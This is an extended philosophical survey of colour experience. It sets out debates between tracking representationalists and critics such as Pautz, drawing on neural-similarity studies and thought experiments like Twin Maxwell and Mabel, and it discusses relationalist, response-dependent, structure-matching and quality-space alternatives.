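Byrne (2006), in *Comments*, thinks there was never much of a puzzle. Two people look at a chip, and one represents it as pure green while the other represents it as bluish green. If the chip is pure green, that is what makes the first person right. We might never be able to tell who is right, but Byrne does not see why that should be a problem. He suspects that critics assume normal people cannot misperceive colours, which is what they were supposed to show.

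Cohen and colleagues complain that this only restates the question. Byrne is right that a fact can exist even if we can't discover it, and his answer would be enough if we already knew what each person represents. But a tracking theorist has to derive those contents from physical relations between brains and surfaces. Pautz therefore asks what general theory of representation implies that John represents a reflectance type the chip has and Jane represents one it lacks. Byrne and Hilbert have not supplied such a theory.

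### How optimal conditions decide who is wrong

Whether anyone is wrong depends largely on how the theory defines optimal conditions. If each person's optimal conditions are those in which their own eyes and brain work normally for them, then John and Jane both see the chip in optimal conditions and both are right. The result is pluralism. If there is one standard for the whole species, at least one of them can fall short of it, but the theorist has to say where the standard comes from.

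Removing interference would not give us a standard for colour experience, because people would still disagree about how colours look after we corrected for the yellowish pigments in front of the retina and adopted a standard mix of cones. *Seeing through another's eyes* reports that differences in how colours look do not depend on the density of those pigments or on the ratio of long- to medium-wavelength cones. That ratio ranges from 1:1 to 16:1 in normal eyes, according to Emery and Webster's *Individual differences in color vision*.

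The same problem arises for a single person when viewing conditions change. In *Unique yellow shifts for small and brief stimuli in the central retina*, most people saw small, brief flashes of light as greener than larger, longer ones, so the wavelength that looks pure yellow depends on the light's size and duration. *Color discrimination repetition distorts color representations* reports that, after training in telling colours apart, one group's pure yellow and another group's pure blue shifted towards the colour they had practised on. A theorist could stipulate a large, steady light and an untrained observer as the standard, but natural selection does not seem to have favoured those conditions over slightly different ones.

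The theorist could also take the average person as the standard. In Block's tally, this would put pure green at about 504 nanometres. But a person could then start misperceiving colours because other people were born or died, even if nothing changed in the person or the surface. Byrne's undiscoverable fact is more attractive, but nobody has yet said what it could consist in.

### Could colours be relative to perceivers?

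Relationalists such as Jonathan Cohen hold that a colour is a relation between an object, a perceiver and the circumstances. A colour chip can be pure blue for John and greenish blue for Jane, just as a coat can be too big for one person and too small for another. On this view, neither perceiver is wrong, and nothing is pure blue independently of a perceiver and circumstances.

Hansen sets out some objections to relationalism from the philosopher Mario Gómez-Torrente. Colours look like properties of things themselves that do not involve us. Relationalism also seems to imply that if your eyes were slightly different, a pure green light in front of you would stop being pure green, which sounds false. Cohen could reply that the light would stop being pure green for you, which is true. Reductive representationalists who accept relationalism also risk circularity. If being blue for John consists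 in causing blue experiences in him, then blueness cannot also explain what makes those experiences blue. To avoid this, they would have to describe John's response without mentioning experience, perhaps as a brain state, and colours would then no longer be simply ways of reflecting light.

Gómez-Torrente tries to keep colours objective by comparing "green" with "hot". Two people with different standards can disagree about whether bath water is hot, although both are talking about temperature. Hansen points out that they cannot both be right if they disagree about which of two baths is hotter. Yet one person with normal vision finds a light of 500 nanometres greener than one of 510, another finds the opposite, and neither seems to be mistaken. Hansen then considers "mild", since one day can be milder than another because it is warmer or because it is cooler, depending on where the ideal lies.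 But even people who agree that 500 nanometres is pure green might disagree about whether 490 or 510 is closer to it. In any case, the proposal is about colour words, and John and Jane could agree on how to use the word "blue" even though the chip still looked different to them.

### How much variation counts against tracking

Actual variation makes tracking theories less attractive but does not refute them. Pautz, who rejects these theories, does not rely on it, because John and Jane may be picking up different properties of the chip. But a tracking theorist who accepts pluralism has trouble explaining how two people could have the same experience of different chips, and one who rejects pluralism must explain what makes one normal person right.

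Primitivists can face the same problem. Byrne notes that someone who thinks surfaces have simple, irreducible colours must also say whether the chip is pure blue or greenish blue, and what makes John or Jane right about it. Chalmers and Pautz do not have to choose between John and Jane, but only because they think everyone is always wrong about such colours.

A more decisive objection would need two people who track exactly the same reflectances but see different colours. John and Jane are not a clear example, because their brain states seem to respond to different ranges of surfaces.

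## Evidence that the brain shapes sensory qualities

Nobody has yet found two people who clearly track the same reflectances but see different colours. Pautz argues that research on the brain shows that there could be such people. His thesis, which he calls internal dependence, is that two subjects could track the same properties yet have different experiences because their internal states differ. This is weaker than phenomenal internalism, because it allows that things other than the brain also shape experience. But it is incompatible with any theory on which the character of an experience depends only on what the subject's conscious states track. It would also undermine the suggestion that our reactions determine only how similar colours are, not which colours we see.

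### Do similar experiences have similar neural patterns?

Researchers measure the activity that each colour or smell produces at many points in the brain, which gives a list of numbers for each stimulus. Two stimuli are neurally similar if their lists correlate. The researchers then check whether stimuli that look or smell alike are also neurally similar.

In *Decoding and Reconstructing Color from Responses in Human Visual Cortex*, Brouwer and Heeger (2009) studied colour with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects neural activity indirectly through changes in the blood. From the activity in several visual areas, a computer program could work out which colour someone was looking at. It did best with V1, the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. But the most similar colours produced the most similar activity only in two later areas, V4 and VO1. So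 activity in V1 carries plenty of information about colour but does not match how similar the colours look to us.

Brain scanners average over huge numbers of neurons, but Bohon, Hermann and colleagues (2016), in *Representation of Perceptual Color Space in Macaque Posterior Inferior Temporal Cortex*, analysed recordings from single cells in and around V4 in two macaque monkeys. They compared 300 cells in patches that respond strongly to colour, called globs, with 181 cells between the patches. The monkeys saw shapes in 45 hues, each at three levels of luminance. Hues that produced more similar responses across the cells tended to be closer together in CIELUV, a colour space designed so that equal distances look equally different. This correlation was stronger in the globs than between them.

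The monkeys did not judge how similar any colours looked, so the match is between monkey neurons and a colour space designed for human vision. Monkeys and humans detect colours about equally well, which makes the comparison reasonable. More importantly, CIELUV coordinates come from a formula that weights measurements of light by the sensitivities of a standard human eye, so V4 also matches something we can compute from the light. Pautz therefore goes too far when he writes that V4 similarity is "the only good predictor" of how similar colours look. He could reply that the formula predicts similarity only because its designers fitted it to human vision.

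For smell, Pautz relies on an fMRI study by Howard and colleagues (2009) of the posterior piriform cortex, a smell-processing area of the brain. People rated odours as smelling more alike when the odours produced more similar patterns of activity there. The pattern for citrusy R-limonene was closer to the pattern for citral than to the pattern for minty R-carvone, so it matched smell rather than chemical structure. This is better evidence for Pautz's purposes than the monkey study, because the researchers compared brain activity directly with how things smelled to people.

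The evidence on pain is about intensity. Pautz (2006), in *Sensory Awareness Is not a Wide Physical Relation*, notes that doubling the strength of an electric shock more than doubles the pain. He cites Coghill and colleagues (1999), among others, for the claim that pain intensity rises linearly with the firing rates of neurons in many cortical areas. Coghill's team used positron emission tomography, which measures blood flow, so the claim about firing rates is an inference. Pain intensity is also a weaker example than smell. A stronger shock generally hurts more, so a tracking theorist can say that pain represents the strength of the disturbance on a different scale, as with loudness.

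Goddard and Mullen (2025), in *Temporal Evolution of Color Representations Measured with Magnetoencephalography*, recorded the magnetic fields that brain activity produces to track how the activity changes from moment to moment. They tested eight people, three more than Brouwer and Heeger, with 14 hues at three levels of luminance and over 3,800 trials per person. They compared the similarities among the responses with three models, based respectively on how differently two colours affect the cones, how different they look, and whether people give them the same name. All three models correlated with the data, and their separate contributions changed over time. The responses first clustered into broad groups of hues and then separated into finer shades. The similarity between the brain's responses to blue and purple therefore depends on when one measures them, and Pautz does not specify a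 time in his argument.

The laboratories also disagree about where colour is easiest to decode. In *Representation of Cone-Opponent Color Space in Macaque Early Visual Cortices* (2022), a program distinguished eight hues more accurately from activity in V4 than from activity in V1, in every monkey tested. Brouwer and Heeger found the reverse in people. The macaque result does not contradict their finding about similarity, because activity in an area can distinguish colours well without being more alike for colours that look more alike. Together, the studies make it likely that some stage of processing after the receptors reflects perceived similarity much better than the physical stimulus does, but they do not establish that V4 is the only such stage.

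### A grape, a ball and a leaf

Pautz uses these findings to predict what an imaginary perceiver, Twin Maxwell, would experience. Maxwell, an ordinary human, looks at a purple grape, a blue ball and a green leaf. His V4 response to the ball is more like his response to the grape than his response to the leaf, and he groups the ball with the grape. Twin Maxwell belongs to a human-like species that evolved separately. He has the same V4 responses as Maxwell to the grape and the leaf. But his species is wired differently beyond the eye, so his response to the ball is more like his response to the leaf, and he groups the ball with the leaf.

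Maxwell's and Twin Maxwell's responses to the ball track the same reflectance type. If blue is a large set of reflectances, the same set normally causes both responses. This is possible because the two men's eyes can send the same signals, and the wiring determines only which pattern those signals produce in V4. Similarly, a mercury thermometer and an electric one can register the same temperatures by different means.

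The argument then runs:

1. In humans, neural similarity predicts how similar colours look, and similarity between the reflectances themselves does not.
2. Maxwell's response to the ball is close to his response to the grape, whereas Twin Maxwell's is close to his response to the leaf.
3. So the ball probably looks bluish to Maxwell and greenish to Twin Maxwell.
4. Both responses track the same reflectance type.
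5. If a tracking theory is true, two people whose conscious visual states track the same reflectance types have the same colour experiences.
6. So tracking theories are probably false.

The fifth step follows from both of the main definitions of tracking. On Tye's definition, both responses have the same content, since in normal light and with a healthy visual system, each occurs when, and because, something has the ball's type of reflectance. They also have the same content on Dretske's definition, since each evolved to indicate that reflectance type. We can also suppose that both responses are equally available to thought and action, so the role condition does not distinguish them. The V4 responses are then like the English word "dog" and the French word "chien", which are different words with the same meaning.

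Chalmers had already argued that we can conceive of two people who track the same reflectance but see different colours. Tye replies that something conceivable may still be impossible, as water without hydrogen is. That reply does not work against Pautz, because he does not rely on conceivability to show that the twins could see different colours. He stipulates only physical facts about them, which evolution could have produced, and infers their experiences from a regularity found in actual brains. Pautz (2006) argues that even a dualist should accept this inference. If separate laws of nature connect brain states with experiences, those laws would still have held had our wiring evolved a little differently, just as the law of gravitation would still have held had humans evolved to be heavier.

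Pluralism about colour does not help either. It lets John and Jane each detect a different colour of the same chip, but Maxwell and Twin Maxwell detect the same colour of the ball, even if the ball has many colours.

Pautz describes a similar pair for smell. Your twin has the same receptors as you but different wiring. As a result, his response to R-limonene is more like his response to minty R-carvone than his response to citral, and he groups R-limonene with R-carvone. The evidence suggests that R-limonene smells minty to him and citrusy to you, even though you both detect the same molecule. A tracking theorist who found a flaw in the colour case would still have to deal with this one.

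### Mabel and the orange chip

The colour case is awkward because the twins differ only in their response to the ball, yet colours vary continuously, and surfaces slightly more purple or more green than the ball would also produce responses. If only the response to the ball differed, Twin Maxwell's colours would jump abruptly at that point. More realistically, his species would respond slightly differently to a whole range of surfaces. Pautz's original version, in the 2006 paper, has this form and uses the distinction between unique and binary hues.

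According to the opponent-process theory, activity above the resting rate signals red in the red-green channel and yellow in the yellow-blue channel, while activity below it signals green and blue respectively. If a light produces activity of +0.6 in the red-green channel and −0.4 in the yellow-blue channel, the theory predicts that the colour will look 60 per cent reddish and 40 per cent bluish. If one channel is at rest and the other is not, the colour looks unmixed.

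Pautz argues that natural selection did not determine exactly how these channels respond. Our ancestors needed to tell fruit from leaves, and many slightly different response curves would have served them equally well. So we can imagine Mabel, whose species has the same receptors as ours but different wiring beyond them. An orange chip activates both of Maxwell's channels, but it puts Mabel into the state that Maxwell is in when he looks at a pure red chip. She says that the orange chip has an unmixed colour, and she sorts it accordingly.

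| | Maxwell, orange chip | Maxwell, red chip | Mabel, orange chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active channels | Both | Red-green only | Red-green only |
| What the state tracks | Orange reflectance | Red reflectance | Orange reflectance |
| How the subject describes the colour | As a mixture | As unmixed | As unmixed |
| Experience, if tracking fixes it | Orange | Red | Orange |
| Experience, judging by brain and behaviour | Orange | Red | Red |

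When Mabel and Maxwell both look at the orange chip, they track the same property but differ internally. If their experiences differ, internal dependence is true. When Maxwell looks at the red chip while Mabel looks at the orange one, they are alike internally but track different properties. If their experiences are alike in this case, then things can look the same to two people who track different properties.

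The second test requires a stronger verdict than the first. Someone could hold that wiring and surroundings both matter, and so expect Mabel's experience to differ from both of Maxwell's. The studies of V4 and smell do not rule out this view, because none of their subjects had neural patterns that had come to track different things. The main evidence about the second test is that Mabel says and does what Maxwell does when he sees red.

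Behaviour matters to the first test too, because the two opponent channels are partly hypothetical. Pautz acknowledges that the opponent cells between the eye and the cortex do not respond quite as the theory requires, and that colour cells in the cortex do not seem to fall into two distinct classes. He therefore also argues from behaviour. If two people had the same colour experiences and the same other mental states, they would be disposed to sort colours in the same way. Mabel and Maxwell are disposed to sort them differently, so he concludes that their experiences differ. This principle is plausible, though less secure than a measurement, since a difference in sorting might come from processing after the experience.

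### What the correlation can show

Tracking theorists can reject the third step and say that the ball looks blue to both Maxwell and Twin Maxwell. The neural studies compare brain activity with experience in normal subjects, in whom each pattern of activity also tracks its own range of stimuli. No experiment has changed the pattern while keeping what it tracks the same, so the studies cannot show directly whether the look of a colour depends on the pattern or on what it tracks. In addition, V4 might be involved in judging how similar two colours are rather than in seeing them.

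Pautz's argument is compatible with the view that V4 activity constitutes experience, the view that it causes experience, and even dualism. It requires only that experience depend on such activity in a way that would carry over to Twin Maxwell. A tracking theorist therefore cannot answer it just by pointing out that a correlation in V4 need not show what experience consists in. They have to deny that experience depends on V4 activity in this way, and so need another explanation of why neural similarity and perceived similarity go together.

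Pautz thinks the only alternative is luck. The names "Ned" and "Fred" look alike, but nobody expects the people to look alike, because the form of a name has nothing to do with the person it stands for. If brain states stood for colours in the same way, there would be no reason for similar states to go with similar colours. Zhao also concludes, in *Phenomenal Character, Representational Content, and the Internal Correlation of Experience* (2015), that a strong correlation between experiences and neural states is unlikely if tracking representationalism is true.

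The philosopher Bill Brewer suggested to Pautz that evolution might explain the match, since creatures would tend to evolve similar brain states for detecting similar qualities. Brewer was defending naive realism, but tracking theorists could say the same. Pautz replies that the similarity of two brain states depends on the physical similarity of the stimuli, the receptors and the later wiring, which reflects what a species needed to tell apart. None of these has to correspond to any objective similarity between the qualities.

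Tracking theorists can better explain why neural similarity matches perceived similarity if they make similarity relative to perceivers. On this view, blue resembles purple for us because the two affect our brains in similar ways, so the match is not a coincidence. But the view also implies that Twin Maxwell sees exactly the same purple, blue and green as Maxwell, yet finds on careful comparison that the blue looks more like the green than the purple. It is hard to believe that the three colours look just the same to both men. A tracking theorist can accept this consequence without contradiction, but it separates the similarities we notice among our experiences from what those experiences are like, and representationalism was supposed to explain both.

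Another possibility is that both men are aware of the same colour in different ways. Pautz attributes such a view to the naive realists Craig French and Ian Phillips, who accept that differences in the brain can affect how someone perceives a colour. A representationalist could likewise say that the twins' experiences represent the same content in different ways, as Lycan does to distinguish seeing a round coin from feeling it. But if a difference in the way of representing can make the same ball look blue to one person and green to another, the represented property no longer explains the quality each person experiences.

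### Could use or evolution separate the twins?

The twins do different things with the ball, so *Wide Representationalism (About Qualia)* objects that the argument might not apply to theories that base content on use. But Pautz applies the case to consumer theories such as Millikan's in the 2006 paper. In his example, each man's behaviour succeeds in the way it did for his ancestors only if the object has the same reflectance.

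This is true if Pautz stipulates it, but a use theorist can change the example. Pautz describes a foodstuff that is poisonous to you and smells foul, but that another creature relies on for food. You both detect the same molecules, but you recoil and the creature eats. A use theorist can say that your state represents poison and the creature's represents food, and so correctly predict that your experiences differ. But this does not explain why your experience presents a foul smell, because being poisonous is not a smell. Pautz can also return to a case in which the two species benefit in the same way from detecting the same reflectance, and differ only in sorting behavior that never affected their survival.

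In a comment on the same blog post, Eric Thomson suggests that Dretske could distinguish the twins by the information their brains extract. Two people can learn different things from the same photograph of a newspaper, one that there is writing on the page and the other that Kennedy is dead. Similarly, two brains might take different information from the same signals in the eye. This explains many differences between perceivers well, but in Pautz's cases both brain states carry the information that the object has one particular reflectance type. The tracking theorist would have to find further information that only one of the states carries and that explains the difference between blue and green.

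On a compositional version of the theory, that difference would come from the parts of the brain state. When Maxwell sees an orange that is equally reddish and yellowish, both of his channels have an activity of 0.5. Mabel's red-green channel has an activity of 1.0, and her yellow-blue channel is at rest. Pautz points out, about a case like hers, that a tracking theorist must also assign contents to the parts by what they track. In her species, an activity of 1.0 in the red-green channel tracks surfaces that are 50 per cent reddish, and a resting yellow-blue channel tracks surfaces that are 50 per cent yellowish. Together, these give Mabel's state the same content as Maxwell's, even though her yellow-blue channel is at rest, just as two thermometers with different scales can register the same temperature.

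The tracking theorist might instead argue that creatures like Mabel could not exist, because a brain state cannot track a property unless its internal structure matches the structure of what it tracks. This is plausible for shape. Pautz imagines Percy, who responds sensibly to square things, and Twin Percy, whose brain makes him treat square things as round. Twin Percy would keep reaching and stepping wrongly, so natural selection would be unlikely to produce his species. Even if it did, Tye could deny that conditions were optimal for Twin Percy.

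Evolution constrains colour experience much less than shape experience. Suppose that a nourishing fruit and a poisonous one are almost the same greenish blue. A species might do best if one fruit caused a mixed state and the other an unmixed state, so that its members could easily tell them apart. Selection would then favour states that exaggerate a small difference between surfaces, and those states would still track the surfaces that cause them. So the match that tracking theorists need may hold for shape, but their definitions of tracking don't guarantee it for colour.

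### Is one of them wrong about the ball?

Alex Byrne and Michael Tye replied in 2006 that one of the twins might be misperceiving the ball. This reply accepts that the ball looks different to the two twins, so it needs an account of representation on which one twin's state represents a reflectance type that the ball lacks. Neither Tye's definition nor Dretske's provides such an account, because both twins are looking at the ball in normal light with visual systems that are working as they evolved to.

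Pautz supports this with a thought experiment in which you are given a complete physical description of both species, including their history, wiring, surroundings and behaviour, but are not told which of them is human. Nothing in the description would show that conditions are optimal for one species and not for the other. If the correct way of sorting were the one that best fits the real similarities among reflectances, it would be remarkable luck for us to have ended up with it, because many ways of sorting would have served our ancestors equally well before colour vision evolved. That standard might even count against us, since Maxwell would be the one who sorts the ball wrongly if Pautz is right about the reflectance curves.

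A theorist could still insist that one twin is right, even if nobody could discover which, as Byrne does about ordinary disagreements over colour. This preserves the claim that colours are reflectances, but it gives up tracking as the explanation of how we represent them. If Maxwell and Twin Maxwell track the same reflectance but represent different ones, something about their brains must help determine which colour each represents. Theories designed to accommodate Pautz's result start by accepting that the brain has this role.

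## Intermediate theories: response-dependent colours and structure matching

If the brain helps to determine which colour someone sees, then tracking reflectances cannot fully explain colour experience, but the rest of the explanation might still be physical. Some philosophers hold that colours themselves depend partly on the brain's responses. Others keep the same account of colours but hold that a brain state's own structure helps to determine its content.

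### Colours as powers to affect us

Response-dependent theories treat colours as powers to affect perceivers, much as being poisonous is a power to harm whoever eats the thing. A berry can be poisonous to people but not to birds, and a colour can likewise be relative to a kind of perceiver. Let N1 be the brain state that the blue ball causes in Maxwell, and N2 the state it causes in Twin Maxwell, whose species has different wiring behind the eye. On the version Pautz considers strongest, the bluish quality Maxwell experiences is the property of normally causing N1 in members of his kind, and the greenish quality Twin Maxwell experiences is the property of normally causing N2 in members of his own kind. The ball has both properties, so the two men can correctly represent different properties of it even though their brain states track the same reflectance type. Pautz calls such a visual system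 "narcissistic" because it represents how objects affect it.

The theory also handles similarity well. Two powers resemble each other if their effects do. Blue and purple things cause similar activity in later visual areas, so the powers are similar even if the reflectance curves are not. The same goes for the two citrus smells. On this theory, the same responses determine which colours we see and how similar they are, whereas a tracking theorist who makes similarity relative to our brains has to separate the two.

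Pautz names Gilbert Harman and Uriah Kriegel as defenders of this version, although *Objectivity and Subjectivity Revisited* lists Harman among those who define colours by the experiences they cause. Jonathan Cohen does define colours this way. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his book *The Red and the Real*, he holds that something is red just in case it causes reddish experiences in the right perceivers and circumstances. Cohen describes relationalism as a family of theories, because its defenders disagree about which perceivers and circumstances are right.

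Sydney Shoemaker's theory separates colours from the qualities that give experience its character. In *Introspection and Phenomenal Character*, he wants to allow that red things might look to one person the way green things look to another without either person being wrong about any colours. He therefore holds that experience represents both colours, which are objective properties of surfaces, and "phenomenal properties", which are dispositions of the same surfaces to produce certain sorts of experience in certain creatures. Two people can see the same red in a tomato by way of different phenomenal properties, and the tomato has both.

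Shoemaker's theory faces the same threat of circularity as relationalism. In *Content, Character and Color I*, Shoemaker (2002) suggests how to start without mentioning colours. To study colour vision in bees, we would first find out which things bees can tell apart and recognise again. That would show which things look alike to them, and only then could we work out which physical properties count as the same bee colour. This explains how experiences could be similar or different, but Shoemaker also uses qualia, features of the experiences themselves, to sort experiences into types. Reductive representationalists wanted to explain those features by what experiences represent. The neural version avoids the problem, because a scientist can describe N1 without mentioning experience.

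### Can the eye detect a power?

Both versions still need to explain why Maxwell's brain state, N1, represents the ball's power to cause N1. Tracking does not seem to explain it. A sleeping pill puts someone to sleep through its chemistry, and its power to cause sleep is not a further cause. Likewise, the ball causes N1 through its reflectance, not through its power to cause N1. N1 also does not seem to have the function of indicating that power, because the power made no difference to the survival of Maxwell's ancestors. Pautz quotes Shoemaker as admitting of this problem, "I have no fully satisfactory answer".

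The ball also has many such powers. It can cause one pattern in Maxwell's visual cortex, another in Twin Maxwell's and a third in Maxwell's retina, each only under certain conditions. The theory must explain why Maxwell's experience represents one of these powers rather than the others. It must also work for shape. Nobody thinks that roundness is a power to cause a brain state, so a single theory of representation would have to imply that we represent an ordinary property when we see that the ball is round, but a power to affect our own brains when we see that it is blue. A theorist could say that the colour system has the function of indicating powers and the shape system has the function of indicating shapes. Pautz replies that it is unclear what would give the colour system that function rather than the function of indicating reflectances or guiding behaviour.

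According to Pautz, Cohen replies that we can obviously think and talk about these powers. For example, the phrase "the property of causing N1 in Maxwell's population" refers to one. So whatever explains how we represent them in thought might also explain how vision represents them.

Pautz answers that we can refer to the power because we have words for its parts, such as "cause" and "population", and rules for combining them. Visual experience, he argues, is more like a picture than a sentence, and it would be incredible if evolution had equipped the visual system with symbols for neural states and populations. This seems to be a good objection to borrowing the explanation from language. Cohen could reply that a visual state represents the power as a whole, without having parts that stand for causes or populations, much as the single word "poisonous" represents a power. But he would then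 need another account of what connects the state to that power, and tracking, the obvious candidate, connects it to the reflectance instead.

### Do colours look like relations?

A simpler objection is that a power to affect Maxwell's species is a relation between the ball and that species, but the ball's blueness looks like a simple feature of its surface rather than a relation between the ball and anyone.

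Shoemaker's work suggests a partial answer. Suppose a shadow falls across part of a table of uniform colour. The shaded part looks different from the rest, but it need not look as if it has a different colour, and nobody is misperceiving anything. Shoemaker argues that the shaded part looks to be in shadow because it looks different, not the other way round, since the two parts can look different even when we can't tell whether the cause is the paint or the light. He concludes that the parts appear to differ in some property other than colour, a power to produce certain experiences.

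The example makes it plausible that we see more than the objective colours of things. But it doesn't show that what we see looks relational, since the darkness of the shaded part also seems to be on the table. A response-dependent theorist can reply that a relation need not look like one, just as a dictionary's heaviness does not feel like a relation to the Earth. This reply is reasonable if we only want to know what colours are, but it is less satisfying for a representationalist, who wants the represented property to explain what the experience is like, including why the colour seems simple.

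### Colours that follow appearances

McGinn, who thinks that objects really have simple colours, still makes those colours depend on perceivers. Pautz states the principle that connects them roughly as follows:

An object has a simple colour C if and only if, and because, it normally causes experiences of C in some normal perceivers under some normal conditions.

On this view, the ball's power to look blue is enough to make it blue, though the power and the blueness are distinct properties. The theory has the odd implication that nothing was coloured before animals could see, because nothing looked coloured. Tomatoes became red only when brains evolved that made them look red.

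The principle guarantees that things have the colours they normally seem to have. Simple colours can also resemble one another exactly as they appear to, whatever the reflectances. The principle also limits how many colours an object has. Chalmers worries that anyone who believes in simple colours must say that every object has all of them, since for any colour there could be creatures to whom the object normally looked that colour. McGinn can reply that merely possible creatures do not count.

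But the principle still allows one object to have several colours. If John and Jane are both normal, the chip that looks pure blue to him and greenish blue to her must have both shades. This is harder to accept if colours are simple properties than if they are reflectance types, which can overlap as large sets do.

McGinn's theory is only partly naturalistic, since it adds simple qualities to the physical world. It also can't use tracking to explain how we represent those qualities, because on this view brains must be able to represent a colour before anything has it. McGinn therefore needs something like the irreducible representation relation that Pautz proposes on his behalf.

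The principle has no explanation. It doesn't follow from logic or a more general law, and it connects two very different things, a simple quality of a surface and a power to affect animals. Pautz asks why objects should have whatever colours our brains happen to attribute to them. The only argument for the principle seems to be that it makes our ordinary beliefs about colour true, and Pautz thinks such beliefs have a bad track record. He concludes that it would be simpler to drop the principle and say that nothing has the simple colours.

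He also raises a problem about borderline cases. A chip seen in light that is neither clearly normal nor clearly abnormal looks a definite shade, slightly different from the one it has in daylight. According to the principle, it is indeterminate whether the chip has that shade. We usually attribute borderline cases of baldness to the imprecision of the word "bald", but it is much stranger to say that a simple quality is neither definitely on the surface nor definitely absent.

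### Tracking colour in general

The philosophers Dalbey and Saad proposed a different compromise in 2022, which they call structure matching tracking intentionalism. It relies on a distinction between general properties and their specific forms. Being coloured is a general property, and being scarlet is a specific way of being coloured. On their theory, someone experiences a quality F if and only if that person is in an internal state that meets the role condition and also meets two further requirements:

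- Tracking: the state tracks some general property of which F is a specific form.
- Matching: of all the specific forms of that general property, F is the one whose structure best fits the structure of the state.

So the environment determines roughly what kind of quality we experience, and the brain determines which one.

When Mabel looks at the orange chip, she goes into the state that Maxwell is in when he sees red. Suppose that this state tracks being coloured in both species. Only one of the two opponent channels is active, so the state's structure is unmixed and best fits an unmixed colour. On Dalbey and Saad's theory, Mabel therefore experiences red. Maxwell's response to the orange chip has a mixed structure, so he experiences orange. This agrees with what the two say and do. Pautz objected in 2006 that theories on which experience depends on both wiring and surroundings would give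 Mabel and Maxwell different experiences when they are in the same brain state. Dalbey and Saad's theory gives them the same experience, as long as the state tracks the same general property in both.

The theory also helps with some of the cases that troubled Tye and Dretske. The traveller to Inverted Earth goes on seeing tomatoes as red because her brain state keeps its structure and still tracks a colour. In Pautz's case of the child with two histories, blue and yellow are both colours, so the structure of the child's brain state can determine which one she hallucinates. The problem would return if the state had tracked colours in one species and smells in the other, but such a case is much harder to imagine in two species that can interbreed.

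Hume's man can experience the missing shade of blue, even if no surface has ever had that shade, as long as his brain state tracks being blue, or being coloured, and has the structure that fits the shade. Olo and reddish green are harder cases because the theory requires the experienced quality to be a specific form of the tracked property. If colours are reflectance types, no reflectance type is olo or reddish green. A physicalist would have to build such contents out of several properties, as Byrne and Hilbert do, whereas a primitivist can say that these are genuine colours that nothing could have.

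The theory does not guarantee that the shade a brain state best fits is the shade of the surface the person is looking at. If shades exclude each other, John and Jane's chip has at most one exact shade, so at least one of the two people is wrong about it. Perhaps most people are wrong about most exact shades. Dalbey and Saad count this as an advantage. The theory allows for much of the lasting but useful error that Mendelovici thought tracking theories wrongly exclude, but it does not allow for a world without any colours to track.

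Like the standard tracking theories, it implies that a brain that has always floated in empty space has no colour experiences, even if it matches yours. Many people find that hard to believe. Dalbey and Saad reply that nobody can deduce from the physical facts that the brain has such experiences, and that common sense doesn't favour the claim that it does. But nobody can deduce that it lacks them either, so the case seems to give little support to either side.

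To meet the tracking requirement, Mabel's state has to track being coloured. If it tracked being orange, matching could select only a shade of orange, and the theory would give the wrong result. Yet on Tye's definition, a state tracks a property only if, in optimal conditions, it occurs whenever that property is present. Mabel's state fails this condition because it does not occur when she looks at a leaf, which is also coloured. Dalbey and Saad acknowledge that their theory may need a different account of tracking from the one that suits ordinary tracking theories. One possibility is that the visual system as a whole tracks colour and each of its states inherits this general content. This would leave unexplained where the system's boundaries lie and why the general property is colour rather than, say, reflecting light.

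### What counts as the closest match

Dalbey and Saad suggest comparing positions in two spaces, one of colours and one of brain states, each arranged by similarity. A brain state matches a colour if it has the same position among the brain states that the colour has among the colours. The state's structure can't match orange by looking like it, because a brain state is not orange.

Suppose that there are only three colours and that the differences between them are 2 for purple and blue, 5 for blue and green, and 6 for purple and green. If three brain states A, B and C differ by 4 (A and B), 10 (B and C) and 12 (A and C), the two arrangements have the same shape, but the neural one is twice as large. A then matches purple, B matches blue and C matches green. Real measurements would not fit so neatly. If the neural differences were 5, 9 and 12, halving them would give 2.5, 4.5 and 6, so the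 best fit would be off by at most 0.5. Dalbey and Saad mention such a margin of error as one way to measure a match. Another is how much of the two arrangements we would have to delete to make the remainders identical. They do not choose between these measures, although different measures could match the same state to different shades, and a very loose one would let almost any state match almost any colour.

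Structure matching can also produce ties. If blue differed from purple and green by the same amount, B would still match blue, but A and C could swap places without changing any of the differences, so structure alone would not determine which of them stood for purple. Actual colour space seems too irregular for such ties. As Shoemaker points out, we can distinguish more shades between pure red and pure yellow than between pure blue and pure green, and adding black turns yellow brown, while darkened blue still looks blue.

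The more serious question is where the colours get their structure. If they are reflectance types and resemble each other as their curves do, the structural mismatch returns, and Maxwell's response to the ball might not best fit blue. A theorist could instead arrange the colours by their effects on human brains. That would give the right results for Maxwell, but the colour Twin Maxwell sees would depend on facts about human brains, even though his species may never have met ours. If colours are simple qualities, they can resemble each other as they appear to, and the match between brain and colour becomes a substantive fact, but the theory no longer reduces colours to anything physical. Dalbey and Saad leave the choice open and say that both options keep their usual drawbacks.

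### Content from a place in a quality space

David Rosenthal's quality-space theory also relies on position but doesn't require tracking. It starts from a perceptual space based on what a creature can tell apart. To explain this ability, Rosenthal supposes that the creature has a matching space of internal states. Berger's *A Defense of Holistic Representationalism* turns this into a theory of content, on which a perceptual state represents red if and only if it has the place among the creature's perceptual states that red has among the colours the creature can distinguish.

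The theory is holistic, because no state has its content independently of the others. So a creature could not have the capacity to see only one colour. But someone whose whole field of view is uniformly red can still see red, since the theory requires only that they could be in the other states.

Berger accepts Pautz's judgment that Maxwell and Twin Maxwell have different experiences, but denies that this judgment supports an irreducible relation. The two men sort the same surface differently, so it has a different place in each man's quality space, and on the holistic theory this is enough to make their experiences differ. The theory also bases similarity on discrimination rather than on the physics of the stimulus, so loudness need not increase in proportion to physical intensity.

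Berger thinks that whether Twin Maxwell is wrong about the surface's colour depends on the standard we use. Twin Maxwell is right by the standard of his own quality space, but wrong by that of an average human space. We could also judge him by the average for his own species, but then we should perhaps give the qualities different names, since they are not quite our colours. Berger does not think much depends on which standard we choose.

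A drawback of this flexibility is that hardly any two people have exactly the same colour experiences, because people almost always differ in the discriminations they make. Berger accepts this but says that their experiences can be similar enough for practical purposes. He proposes comparing whole spaces mathematically to find the points that roughly correspond.

It is also unclear which properties the twins represent. Berger identifies each colour type with a place in a quality space, and holds that a set of reflectances fills that place in a particular creature. If the twins represent the sets of reflectances, they may represent the same thing, in which case content does not explain why their experiences differ. If they represent the property of filling a certain place in their own quality spaces, their contents differ, but colours are relational again, and someone can object that colours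 don't look relational.

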